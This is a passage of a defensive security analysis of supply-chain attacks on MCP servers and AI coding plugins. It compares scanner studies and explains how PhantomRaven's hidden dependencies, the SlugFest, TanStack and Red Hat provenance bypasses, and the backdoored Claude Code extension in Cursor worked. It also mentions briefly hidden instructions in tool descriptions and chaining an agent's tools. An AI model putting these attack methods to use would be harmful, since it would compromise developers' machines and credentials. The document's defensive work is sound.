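The third column is the scanner's precision. To measure it, Kraishan labelled 294 warnings by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes that had any, along with 120 files the scanner had not flagged. One person labelled all 414 items using written rules and counted undecidable cases as false alarms.

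The scanner flagged 425 servers, or 2.96%, for an unpinned dependency. Of the 42 warnings checked, 39 were correct, a precision of 0.93. Multiplying the flagged share by this precision gives a corrected rate of 2.75%, or about 395 servers.

The same calculation gives a very different result for command injection, in which a program lets outside text become part of a command. The scanner flagged 152 servers, or 1.06%, but only 7 of the 42 warnings checked were correct. The corrected rate is 1.06% × 0.17 = 0.18%, or about 25 servers. A text pattern can reliably find a missing version limit because it is visible in a single line. A pattern can also find a line that starts a command, but it can't show whether outside text reaches that line.

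If a registry removed every server flagged for command injection, it would remove about 25 servers that have the flaw and 127 that don't. The estimate of 25 is based on only 42 labels, and the real number could be anywhere from 12 to 47. Kraishan suggests letting the types of warning that are rarely false block a release automatically, and running a second automated check on command injection warnings before a person reviews them. Without that check, reviewers would see about five false alarms for every real flaw and would probably start to ignore the warnings.

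The corrected rates are still likely too low, because the correction removes false alarms without adding the flaws the scanner missed. Of 120 unflagged files, 2 contained a real flaw. If those 120 were typical of the almost 250,000 files scanned, even the low end of the margin of error, 0.5%, would mean the scanner missed flaws in more than 1,200 files, though Kraishan describes the miss rate as small. Both missed flaws involved passing on a caller's token, so that class could be much more common than the table shows.

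The scanner flagged 11.1% of servers for a severe problem, which falls to about 7.6% after correction. Most of these servers accept network connections without a login or from any website. Popularity is a poor guide to which servers are affected. The top tenth by GitHub stars had the lowest share flagged as severe, at 7.5%, but the rate did not fall steadily as popularity rose.

### Why other studies report different rates

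*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers. The two studies counted different things, although this rate is close to the corrected 7.6%. The most common problem in the earlier study was a password or API key left in the code, while in Kraishan's it was open network access. The 7.2% is 42 of 583 servers. The abstract gives a sample of 1,899, but according to the June 2025 text, the researchers scanned only projects with at least ten stars.

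Hasan and colleagues also used a specialised tool, mcp-scan, and found possible hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of four of 73 servers (5.5%). The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Kraishan's patterns found none in 14,353 servers. They would miss disguised instructions, but the gap is so large that the two detectors probably use different criteria for hidden instructions.

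Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 listings from six registries and found 833 vulnerable servers. Their code analysis covered only about 31,000 of the listings, which makes the rate 2.7%. Dividing by all the listings would understate it at 1.2%. Listings are a poor base for percentages in any case, since Guo and colleagues rejected more than half of the entries they collected as placeholders, inactive copies or otherwise of little value.

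Li and Gao used Semgrep, a scanner with fixed rules, and kept only the warnings that concerned a server's tools. They checked 41 of the flagged servers by reading the code and confirmed 37, a precision of 90%. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, measured a precision of only 19% for Semgrep. They counted a warning as correct only if they could make the attack work on an isolated machine, and they treated a warning as unconfirmed if the server needed an account or service they didn't have. Their test compared several scanners on the same 100 servers:

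| Scanner | How it works | Warnings | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | A language model examines the code | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Language model alone | The model reads the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own tool | A model reads selected code, then filters remove weak findings | 150 | 124 | 83% |

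SCAN-MCP's filters gave it high precision but also discarded 44 real flaws. Without them, the tool produced 519 warnings, of which the researchers confirmed 168. AI-Infra-Guard also found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP missed. The test used Grok-4-fast, a language model from 2025, and a newer model would probably do better.

SCAN-MCP can also find flaws that arise only when an agent uses two tools together. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files, and another that can write scripts. An attacker can put `rm` in a script and then use the first tool to run it. Ordinary scanners detect no connection between the tools because neither calls the other in the code.

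Requiring proof that an attack works can greatly shorten a list of findings. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined more than 19,000 MCP server repositories for Trend Micro and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities an AI had identified were exploitable. A headline about thousands of vulnerable servers therefore means little without an explanation of how the vulnerabilities were confirmed.

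### Is it 3% or 88%?

The corrected rate of 2.75% for unpinned dependencies measures something different from FutureSearch's finding that 88% of packages using LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version, which is why the two figures seem hard to reconcile.

Kraishan says the pattern matches "an unconstrained version specifier". This probably means an entry with no limit, such as `litellm` by itself, although Kraishan does not say how the study treated ranges. Such entries are fairly rare because the usual tools add a limit automatically. When a developer adds a package, npm normally writes a range such as `^2.0`, and uv writes a lower limit such as `>=1.80`.

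Ranges like these make up most of FutureSearch's 88%. If Kraishan's scanner did ignore them, a server could pass its check and still install malware published an hour earlier.

A scan of a server's dependency list won't reveal a launch command without a version, such as `npx notes-server`, because the command usually appears in the client's settings or the plugin's configuration. Li and Gao mention that `npx` fetches the newest release when a command asks for `latest`, but neither they nor Kraishan counted how many users start servers this way. The share is probably high, because installation instructions often omit the version. The 2.75% figure is therefore not evidence that 97% of servers have fixed dependencies.

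### Servers that change after the review

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% changed their description, packages or remote address, and 40.6% made at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. The comparison also found that 4.2%, or 370 servers, moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same registry name.

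About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description, which may only mean that someone corrected a typo. A new host is more serious, because a client that looks up the server by name may then send its requests and keys to a different machine. Most of the 370 moves to a new host were probably routine changes of hosting provider, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish these from a takeover.

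A review at installation can go out of date quickly. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Reviewers also can't use the registry to track later changes to a server's tools, because its records don't include them.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), however, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 75.2% of servers never changed their entry. Over 30 days, 11.9% changed theirs. The two studies are closer than they appear because Kraishan's percentages exclude servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed in Kraishan's study and about 25% in Bharti's, although the periods and definitions differ.

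Servers change most often when they are new. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A second review soon after release is therefore likely to be worthwhile.

Bharti, who runs a scanner for registry entries, tested whether it was enough to recheck the servers that had changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, because few servers had any history of changes. A better method is to store a hash of the reviewed description and repeat the review when the hash changes. This would take about 39 reviews a day, compared with 2,700 to recheck the whole registry every week. Bharti still recommends an occasional full check.

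The scanner's verdicts can also be out of date. When Bharti compared 18,543 of them with the registry, 747 referred to descriptions that were no longer in it. About half of those had been out of date from the start, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. These figures cover only descriptions, which are at most 100 characters long, and a server's code can change completely while its description stays the same.

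Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding. This doesn't show that the changes cause the flaws. Kraishan attributes both to careless development, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't adjust for code size, and the scanner is more likely to find a match in a larger project. Servers with a remote endpoint also have an extra address that can change, and may be more likely to have network settings that the scanner flags. It is reasonable to check servers with silent changes first, but the changes are a poor reason to block a server.

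### How a dependency audit works

The scanners above examine a server's own code. A dependency audit, such as the one `npm audit` performs, doesn't read code at all. It compares a list of packages with a list of known problems:

1. The tool lists every package and its exact version, usually from a lock file or the installation folder. For the invented notes-server, this list has seven entries, including hop-rules 3.1.4.
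2. It looks up each entry in an advisory database. Suppose an advisory covers every version of hop-rules below 3.1.6. Version 3.1.4 falls within that range, so it matches.
3. It reports the match, usually with a severity rating and the first fixed version. Someone then has to install the update.

Malware can have advisories too. OSV's *MAL-2026-1504* (2026) covers an npm package from a later wave of the PhantomRaven campaign. Its affected version range starts at 0 and has no upper limit, so every version matches. The entry also gives an address that the malware contacts, which a company can look for in its network logs.

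The audit is fast and its matches are usually accurate, although a program may never use the vulnerable part of a package. It is very useful for finding old flaws such as the one in mcp-remote. But it can miss a problem if the package isn't on the list of dependencies or the problem isn't on the list of known vulnerabilities. With new malware such as the LiteLLM release, the package is on the dependency list, but nobody has reported the malicious version yet.

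### PhantomRaven and its "0 Dependencies"

In October 2025 Koi Security discovered 126 malicious npm packages, in a campaign it named PhantomRaven. The first appeared in August, and npm removed 21 that month, but the attacker then uploaded 80 more, which went unnoticed until October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* gives a total of 86,434 downloads. That is an average of 686 per package, and security scanners and mirrors probably account for many of the downloads.

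An npm dependency normally consists of a name and a version range, but npm also accepts a web address and downloads the package from there. The PhantomRaven packages contained harmless code, such as a program that printed "Hello, world!", and a dependency on an address that the attacker controlled. npm's website didn't count this kind of dependency, so it showed "0 Dependencies". During installation, npm downloaded the hidden package and ran its install script, which stole npm and GitHub tokens and other credentials.

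The copy on npm contained no malicious code, so a scanner that examined only that copy could not have found any. An audit after installation could have listed the hidden package, but it would have flagged it only if a matching advisory existed, and the script had already run by then. A cooldown based on npm's publication dates would not have covered the hidden package because it did not come from the registry.

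Nothing locks the contents of the hidden package when npm first installs it. Koi says this is true every time, because npm downloads the package afresh, but a project's lock file normally holds a hash of the first download, so npm later rejects different contents. Koi also raises the possibility that the attacker sent harmless code to security researchers and malware to everyone else.

Turning off install scripts would have stopped the hidden package from running during installation. Banning web addresses in dependency lists would have blocked most of the packages, but not all. According to Sonatype's *PhantomRaven*, version 1.0.0 of petstore-integration-test used older malware without a web address, and the attacker added the new technique in versions 1.0.3 and 99.0.0.

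Koi believes the attacker chose names that language models tend to invent, such as `unused-imports`, where the real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. This fits some of the packages, but others, such as `@gitlab-test/npm-v10`, look more like a company's internal packages, and a version number as high as 99.0.0 is typical of dependency confusion. The attacker was probably trying several methods at once.

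### Code that never appears on the list

An author can bundle a server and all its dependencies into one file, so that `npx` has no further versions to choose. This protects users from a new malicious release of hop-rules, but an audit will list one package instead of seven. If hop-rules later turns out to have a vulnerability, the bundled copy will still have it, with no separate name or version for the audit to match.

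The audit also misses packages installed after it runs, such as the SDK that Anthropic's Security Guidance plugin installs during its first session. It doesn't cover written instructions, so it would have found nothing wrong with the cloned Paperclip skills. Only the operator can audit a remote server. Even a complete list of packages doesn't help detect one like postmark-mcp, whose one-line change matched no malware signature.

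### What a bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components in a standard format that other tools can read. If the author's build tool creates the SBOM before bundling, it can include all seven packages in notes-server even though users download a single file. An audit can then check the list instead of inferring what the file contains.

An SBOM also helps after an attack. A company that keeps one for every approved plugin can search them all for LiteLLM 1.82.8 within minutes, without starting the plugins or examining each laptop. This would help a lot with MCP servers, since most users don't know which packages theirs contain.

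However, the list has to match what the user runs, and `npx` may install newer versions that aren't on it. An SBOM is therefore much more reliable for a bundled file or a container image than for an ordinary npm package. It has no detection rate of its own, because it only lists components and doesn't show whether any of them is malicious.

### Running the code and watching it

Behavioural scanning means running a package in isolation and recording the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. Koi found PhantomRaven this way, after noticing that many packages contacted the same suspicious domain during installation. The method can detect malware that nobody has reported before, and it can follow a download that a dependency list leaves out. Koi, which sells a behavioural scanner, does not say how many malicious packages the scanner misses.

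Some MCP scanners have been tested on deliberate attacks, though these tools mostly read text or code. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated malicious servers and tried two scanners on them. mcp-scan detected only four, all with malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read code and configuration, reliably found malicious launch commands and malicious code added to a server. Its precision was much worse in Zha and colleagues' test, so it may be better at spotting blatant malware than at judging ordinary mistakes. Cisco's mcp-scanner has a "behavioral" mode that also reads source code instead of running it. In Zha and colleagues' test, it produced two warnings, both wrong.

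Scanning can itself be dangerous. mcp-scan has to start a server to get its tool descriptions, and Zhao and colleagues warn that any malicious start-up code will run before the scan finishes. Hasan and colleagues also had to supply API keys and other settings to get servers running. Anyone scanning an unfamiliar server this way should run the scanner in a container with disposable keys.

Malware can also stay inactive during a scan. The malicious code in event-stream worked only inside one bitcoin wallet, and one trigger for the MemTensor malware was OpenClaw recalling a memory. A scanner that installed either package and monitored it for a minute might have detected nothing unusual. A longer test with realistic tasks is more likely to trigger the malware, but it takes more resources and still can't cover every condition an attacker might choose.

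The result also applies only to the files the scanner ran. To benefit from the test, a company has to keep those exact files, including the dependencies, and install the server from them.

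## Provenance checks: npm's Trusted Publishing flaw and the backdoored Claude Code extension

A company that tests a plugin can keep the exact files it tested. Most users download a package from a registry and trust that it's the one its developers built. Provenance is meant to let them check this, but in 2026 attackers published several sets of malicious packages with valid provenance.

### How a build gets permission to publish

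Suppose the maintainers of the invented notes-server keep its code on GitHub and use npm's Trusted Publishing. A release then works like this:

1. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish notes-server.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it an identity token, a signed message that names the repository, workflow and branch. The token follows a standard called OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
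3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's configuration. If they match, npm gives the workflow a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. The workflow also presents its identity to Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate. The workflow uses it to sign a statement linking the hash of the package file to a repository, a commit and a workflow. Sigstore records the signature in its public log.
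5. The workflow uploads the package and the signed statement.

With Trusted Publishing, the project no longer needs a long-lived npm token that a malicious scanner could steal. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, says packages published this way get provenance automatically unless the maintainer opts out.

The statement follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that also grades how well a build service protects its builds. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't alter another or reach the signing key. npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2, according to SLSA (2026).

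Provenance helps a user of notes-server find out who published the package and what source code went into it, but not whether that code is safe. It identifies the publisher as a workflow, so anyone who can change or hijack that workflow can publish under its identity. The provenance statement also links the package to a commit without showing whether anyone reviewed the code.

### When missing provenance is a warning

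An attacker with a stolen npm token can upload a package from any computer, but can't get Sigstore to certify that it came from the project's workflow. AutoDoc Security Notes, a personal blog, argues that users could have caught the axios attack by checking for this provenance record, which the malicious releases lacked.

The keyv attack of August 2026 left similar evidence as it spread. Endor Labs verified 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages and found that the attackers typically used stolen tokens to publish to other maintainers' packages without provenance. A rule that refused any release with weaker evidence of its origin than the previous one could have blocked many of these versions, but only for packages whose earlier releases had provenance.

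LiteLLM is a harder case. PyPI's Trusted Publishing didn't support the project's build service, so its genuine releases probably had no provenance, and requiring it would have blocked every version. If the project had always published with provenance, an installer could have refused both malicious versions because they had none.

An installer could instead have checked LiteLLM's GitHub repository, which had no tag for either version. That check would have caught this attack, but a tag is weak evidence. The attackers controlled a LiteLLM maintainer's GitHub account by that afternoon, so they might have been able to add one. A signed statement is harder to fake because it contains the hash of the package file.

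Missing provenance doesn't prove a release is malicious. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, recommends publishing from a maintainer's own computer with a strong second login factor as the most secure option for many projects. A release made that way has no npm provenance, because no supported build service produced it.

### Installers don't require it

npm, pip and uv don't require provenance for an ordinary install. npm and PyPI display it on their websites, where a user can look it up. npm also has a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, that verifies the provenance of installed packages. It accepts packages that have none, and it checks the project in the current folder, so it normally misses anything `npx` fetched for a plugin. Python users need a separate tool to verify PyPI's attestations, the signed statements that PyPI stores with its files.

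pnpm has a setting, `trustPolicy`, that can refuse a release with weaker evidence than earlier ones. It would suit a case like axios but, like pnpm's other settings, has no effect on `npx`.

In a July review of its security work, GitHub (2026) says npm version 12 disables install scripts and dependencies from web addresses by default. The first change would have stopped the axios trojan, and the second would have stopped most of PhantomRaven. The review doesn't mention requiring provenance at installation.

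Plugin clients generally leave provenance checks to the package runner. The Agent Plugins manifest has no signature field, and a client that starts `npx` has no standard way to require that notes-server come from a particular repository. Users would have to look up the provenance of each package by hand, including transitive dependencies.

### SlugFest: when a repository name changes hands

Even an installer that required provenance could have accepted a malicious release because of a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing. Bloom Security found the flaw and called it SlugFest. A slug is the part of a GitHub address that names a repository and its owner, such as `notes-team/notes-server`.

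As with the abandoned skill repositories, an attacker may be able to claim an old slug after its owner renames their account, or deletes or moves the repository. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent numeric ID and includes both IDs in the identity token. But npm compared only the slug, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026).

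Suppose the maintainers of notes-server set up Trusted Publishing but never used it, and later renamed their GitHub organisation. An attacker could register the organisation's old name, notes-team, create a repository called notes-server and add a workflow file with the expected name. GitHub would issue the attacker's workflow a genuine token, and npm would accept it. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories.

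The attack worked only if the maintainers had never published through that Trusted Publishing configuration. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes Bloom researcher Golan Myers as saying that npm relied on the address "at least until a version is first published from that repository". The exposed projects had probably set up Trusted Publishing but kept using a token, or moved the repository before their next release.

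Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month, an average of roughly 670 each. GitHub already blocks reuse of some popular repository names, but Myers told Zorz that Bloom counted only packages whose repository names an attacker could claim. It is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

A malicious release published this way would have carried valid provenance with the expected repository slug. If earlier releases had no provenance, even a rule like pnpm's would have counted the attacker's release as an improvement. An installer could compare the release's permanent repository ID with that of earlier releases, but an exposed package had no earlier releases from that configuration.

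Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says that it got its last reply on July 8 and that six further messages went unanswered. GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes through it, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. If the maintainer later changes the repository, a new 48-hour period begins.

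This greatly reduces the risk, because an attacker would have to claim the name within two days of the maintainer setting up the configuration. npm could presumably remove that two-day window for public repositories by looking up the permanent ID during setup. Zorz notes that GitHub hasn't said whether the change also adds a permanent identity to older configurations that had already been used to publish. If Myers's account is right, npm had already added one when those configurations were first used to publish.

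Bloom argues that AI agents increase the danger because they install so many packages. It estimates about 70 installs a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies, but these figures come from the organisations it monitors, which may not be typical. Adebayo (2026) also reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents do choose such packages, but an exposed package isn't necessarily malicious.

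### TanStack: a real workflow that published malware

In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, which makes JavaScript libraries for web applications. TanStack's own account, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, reports that on May 11 they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages without stealing any npm tokens. All of the versions carried valid provenance from TanStack's real release workflow, and the attackers didn't need an abandoned repository name.

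TanStack's security advisory, reproduced by GitLab, describes three weaknesses that the attackers combined. The first was in a TanStack workflow that measured the size of the code. It ran pull requests, which are changes that outsiders can propose, with the main project's access instead of treating them as untrusted. The attackers submitted a pull request, and the workflow ran their code.

That workflow could write to a cache it shared with the separate release workflow, which published the packages. Projects use such caches to avoid downloading the same packages for every build. The attackers placed altered files in the cache, and the release workflow later loaded them. The attackers' code then read the release workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

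The provenance accurately named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the main branch as the source of the build, so an installer that required all three would still have accepted the malware. Comparing the source code with the previous release would not have revealed it either, because the malicious files came from the cache.

Some reports said the packages had SLSA Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disputes this because the build service didn't isolate builds from one another, as Level 3 requires. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is convincing because the Level 3 rules explicitly forbid one build from inserting false entries into another's cache. Meeting Level 3 would not have fixed the unsafe handling of pull requests, and it would not stop an attacker who got malicious code into the repository.

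Unusually, both workflow runs that published malware failed, because TanStack's test step caught a problem. By then the packages were already on npm. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, which could have shortened the attack by hours. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the compromise from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026).

SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, in which someone builds the same commit on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. A clean rebuild of a TanStack package would have differed from the malicious one because it wouldn't have used the poisoned cache. The comparison is straightforward only if the project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same files.

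The worm behind the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some published by the AI company Mistral. A plugin could therefore have received it through a library for using an AI model, as happened with LiteLLM. Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, says the TanStack attack reached it the same day. Mandiant later investigated and found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

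### Red Hat: the right repository, the wrong branch

Proulx (2026) reports in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that the Red Hat packages that carried the Miasma worm also had valid provenance. On June 1, the attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to push a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches.

npm accepted the releases because its configuration specified the workflow's filename but not the branch. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attackers never touched it. The provenance differed from TanStack's in a way that an installer could have checked:

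| Recorded in the provenance | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The genuine one | The genuine one |
| Workflow | The genuine release workflow | A counterfeit under the approved filename |
| Branch | The main branch | A temporary branch |
| Result if an installer accepted only the main branch | Accepts the malware | Refuses the malware |

Maintainers can enforce a similar rule when they publish. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* points out that many npm configurations leave an optional field blank. This is probably the field for a GitHub environment, a group of settings that can require a person's approval and limit which branches may publish. PyPI supports environments too.

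GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a package can now have several configurations, and that npm accepts a release if it matches any of them. A forgotten configuration without a branch restriction would therefore still let an attacker publish, even if the maintainer has added a stricter one.

Attackers have continued to use trusted workflows. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September.

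### Adding a person to the release

npm introduced staged publishing in May 2026. When a maintainer turns it on, a workflow can upload a new version, but npm doesn't release it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. GitHub recommends that workflows have permission only to stage packages. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for npm's malware scan to finish before they can approve a version.

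With this arrangement, the token stolen from TanStack's workflow could have staged the 84 versions but not released them. A maintainer would probably have been suspicious when two unexpected versions of every package appeared within minutes. The protection is weaker if an attacker adds malware to a release the maintainer is expecting, because the maintainer may approve it without comparing the files.

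GitHub also addressed the route through the cache. Since June, workflows triggered by less trusted events, such as an outsider's pull request, can read the shared cache but not change it. This would have interrupted the TanStack attack before the release workflow loaded the altered files. Plugin users benefit from both changes without doing anything, but staged publishing, unlike the cache restriction, works only if a package's maintainers turn it on.

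### An altered Claude Code extension in Cursor

A package can also change after its publisher releases it. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace for VS Code extensions served malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific Time, a little over 11 hours.

Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, named version 2.1.313 and reported that no more than 5,000 users were affected. An updated version, available in Japanese as Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, adds version 2.1.312 and says both were for Windows and macOS. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) attributes the 5,000 figure to the news site BleepingComputer, but it was in Cursor's first notice.

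The altered extension collected information about the computer, including the username, working directories, Git email address, public IP address and names of environment variables. The names alone don't reveal passwords, but an attacker can use a name such as `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` to identify computers worth returning to.

The extension then tried to install an SSH backdoor by adding the attackers' key to the computer's list of accepted keys, turning on the SSH service and opening a reverse tunnel. In a reverse tunnel, the victim's computer connects to the attackers' server, and the attackers log in through that connection. This can get past a firewall that blocks only incoming connections. To keep the tunnel open, the extension set up a background task that retried the connection about every 60 seconds.

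According to Cursor, a mistake in the malicious code kept the backdoor from working unless someone had started Cursor with administrator privileges, which is rare. As with LiteLLM, the mistake seems to have limited the damage. Removing the extension may not be enough on an affected computer, because the SSH key and the background task are stored elsewhere.

### How the altered copies reached the marketplace

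Cursor traced the attack to a credential it had given Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that the exposed credential let the attackers move step by step through Cursor's data and systems. According to Cursor's statement in Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026), the attackers found another credential in the exposed data. They used it to put the altered extension directly on the cache that served the marketplace.

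Unlike TanStack's cache, this one stored finished extensions for users to download, so the attackers didn't have to interfere with a build or publish anything through Anthropic's account. Cursor says that Anthropic did not develop the malicious versions, and nothing in its explanation suggests a problem with Anthropic's own releases. Stronger security in Anthropic's build process would therefore not have kept the altered copies out of Cursor.

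### The comparison Cursor needed to make

Cursor could have detected the change by comparing the downloaded extension's hash with one that Anthropic had signed. The attackers could not have signed the altered file's hash without Anthropic's key. If Anthropic had never released a version with that number, Cursor could have refused the file because no signed hash existed for it.

The signature has to come from someone the attackers don't control. Provenance from Anthropic's build service would have worked, provided Cursor knew which repository to expect and refused files without a matching provenance statement. A plain hash stored on the same cache as the extension would not have helped, because the attackers could have replaced both. A verified badge next to Anthropic's name would not have been enough, since the name in the listing was correct.

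A marketplace can also sign extensions itself, as Microsoft does for its VS Code marketplace. VS Code checks the signature during installation. If Cursor had signed extensions in a similar way and kept the signing key away from the cache, its editor could have rejected the altered file. Anthropic's own signature would give stronger protection, because it would still work if attackers gained control of the marketplace's signing system.

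Pinning a version would not have been reliable, because the attackers could have put an altered file on the cache under any version number. A one-day cooldown would have outlasted the attack, but it would have helped only if the editor could trust the release date. Someone who can replace files on a marketplace's server may be able to keep the date of an older, genuine release.
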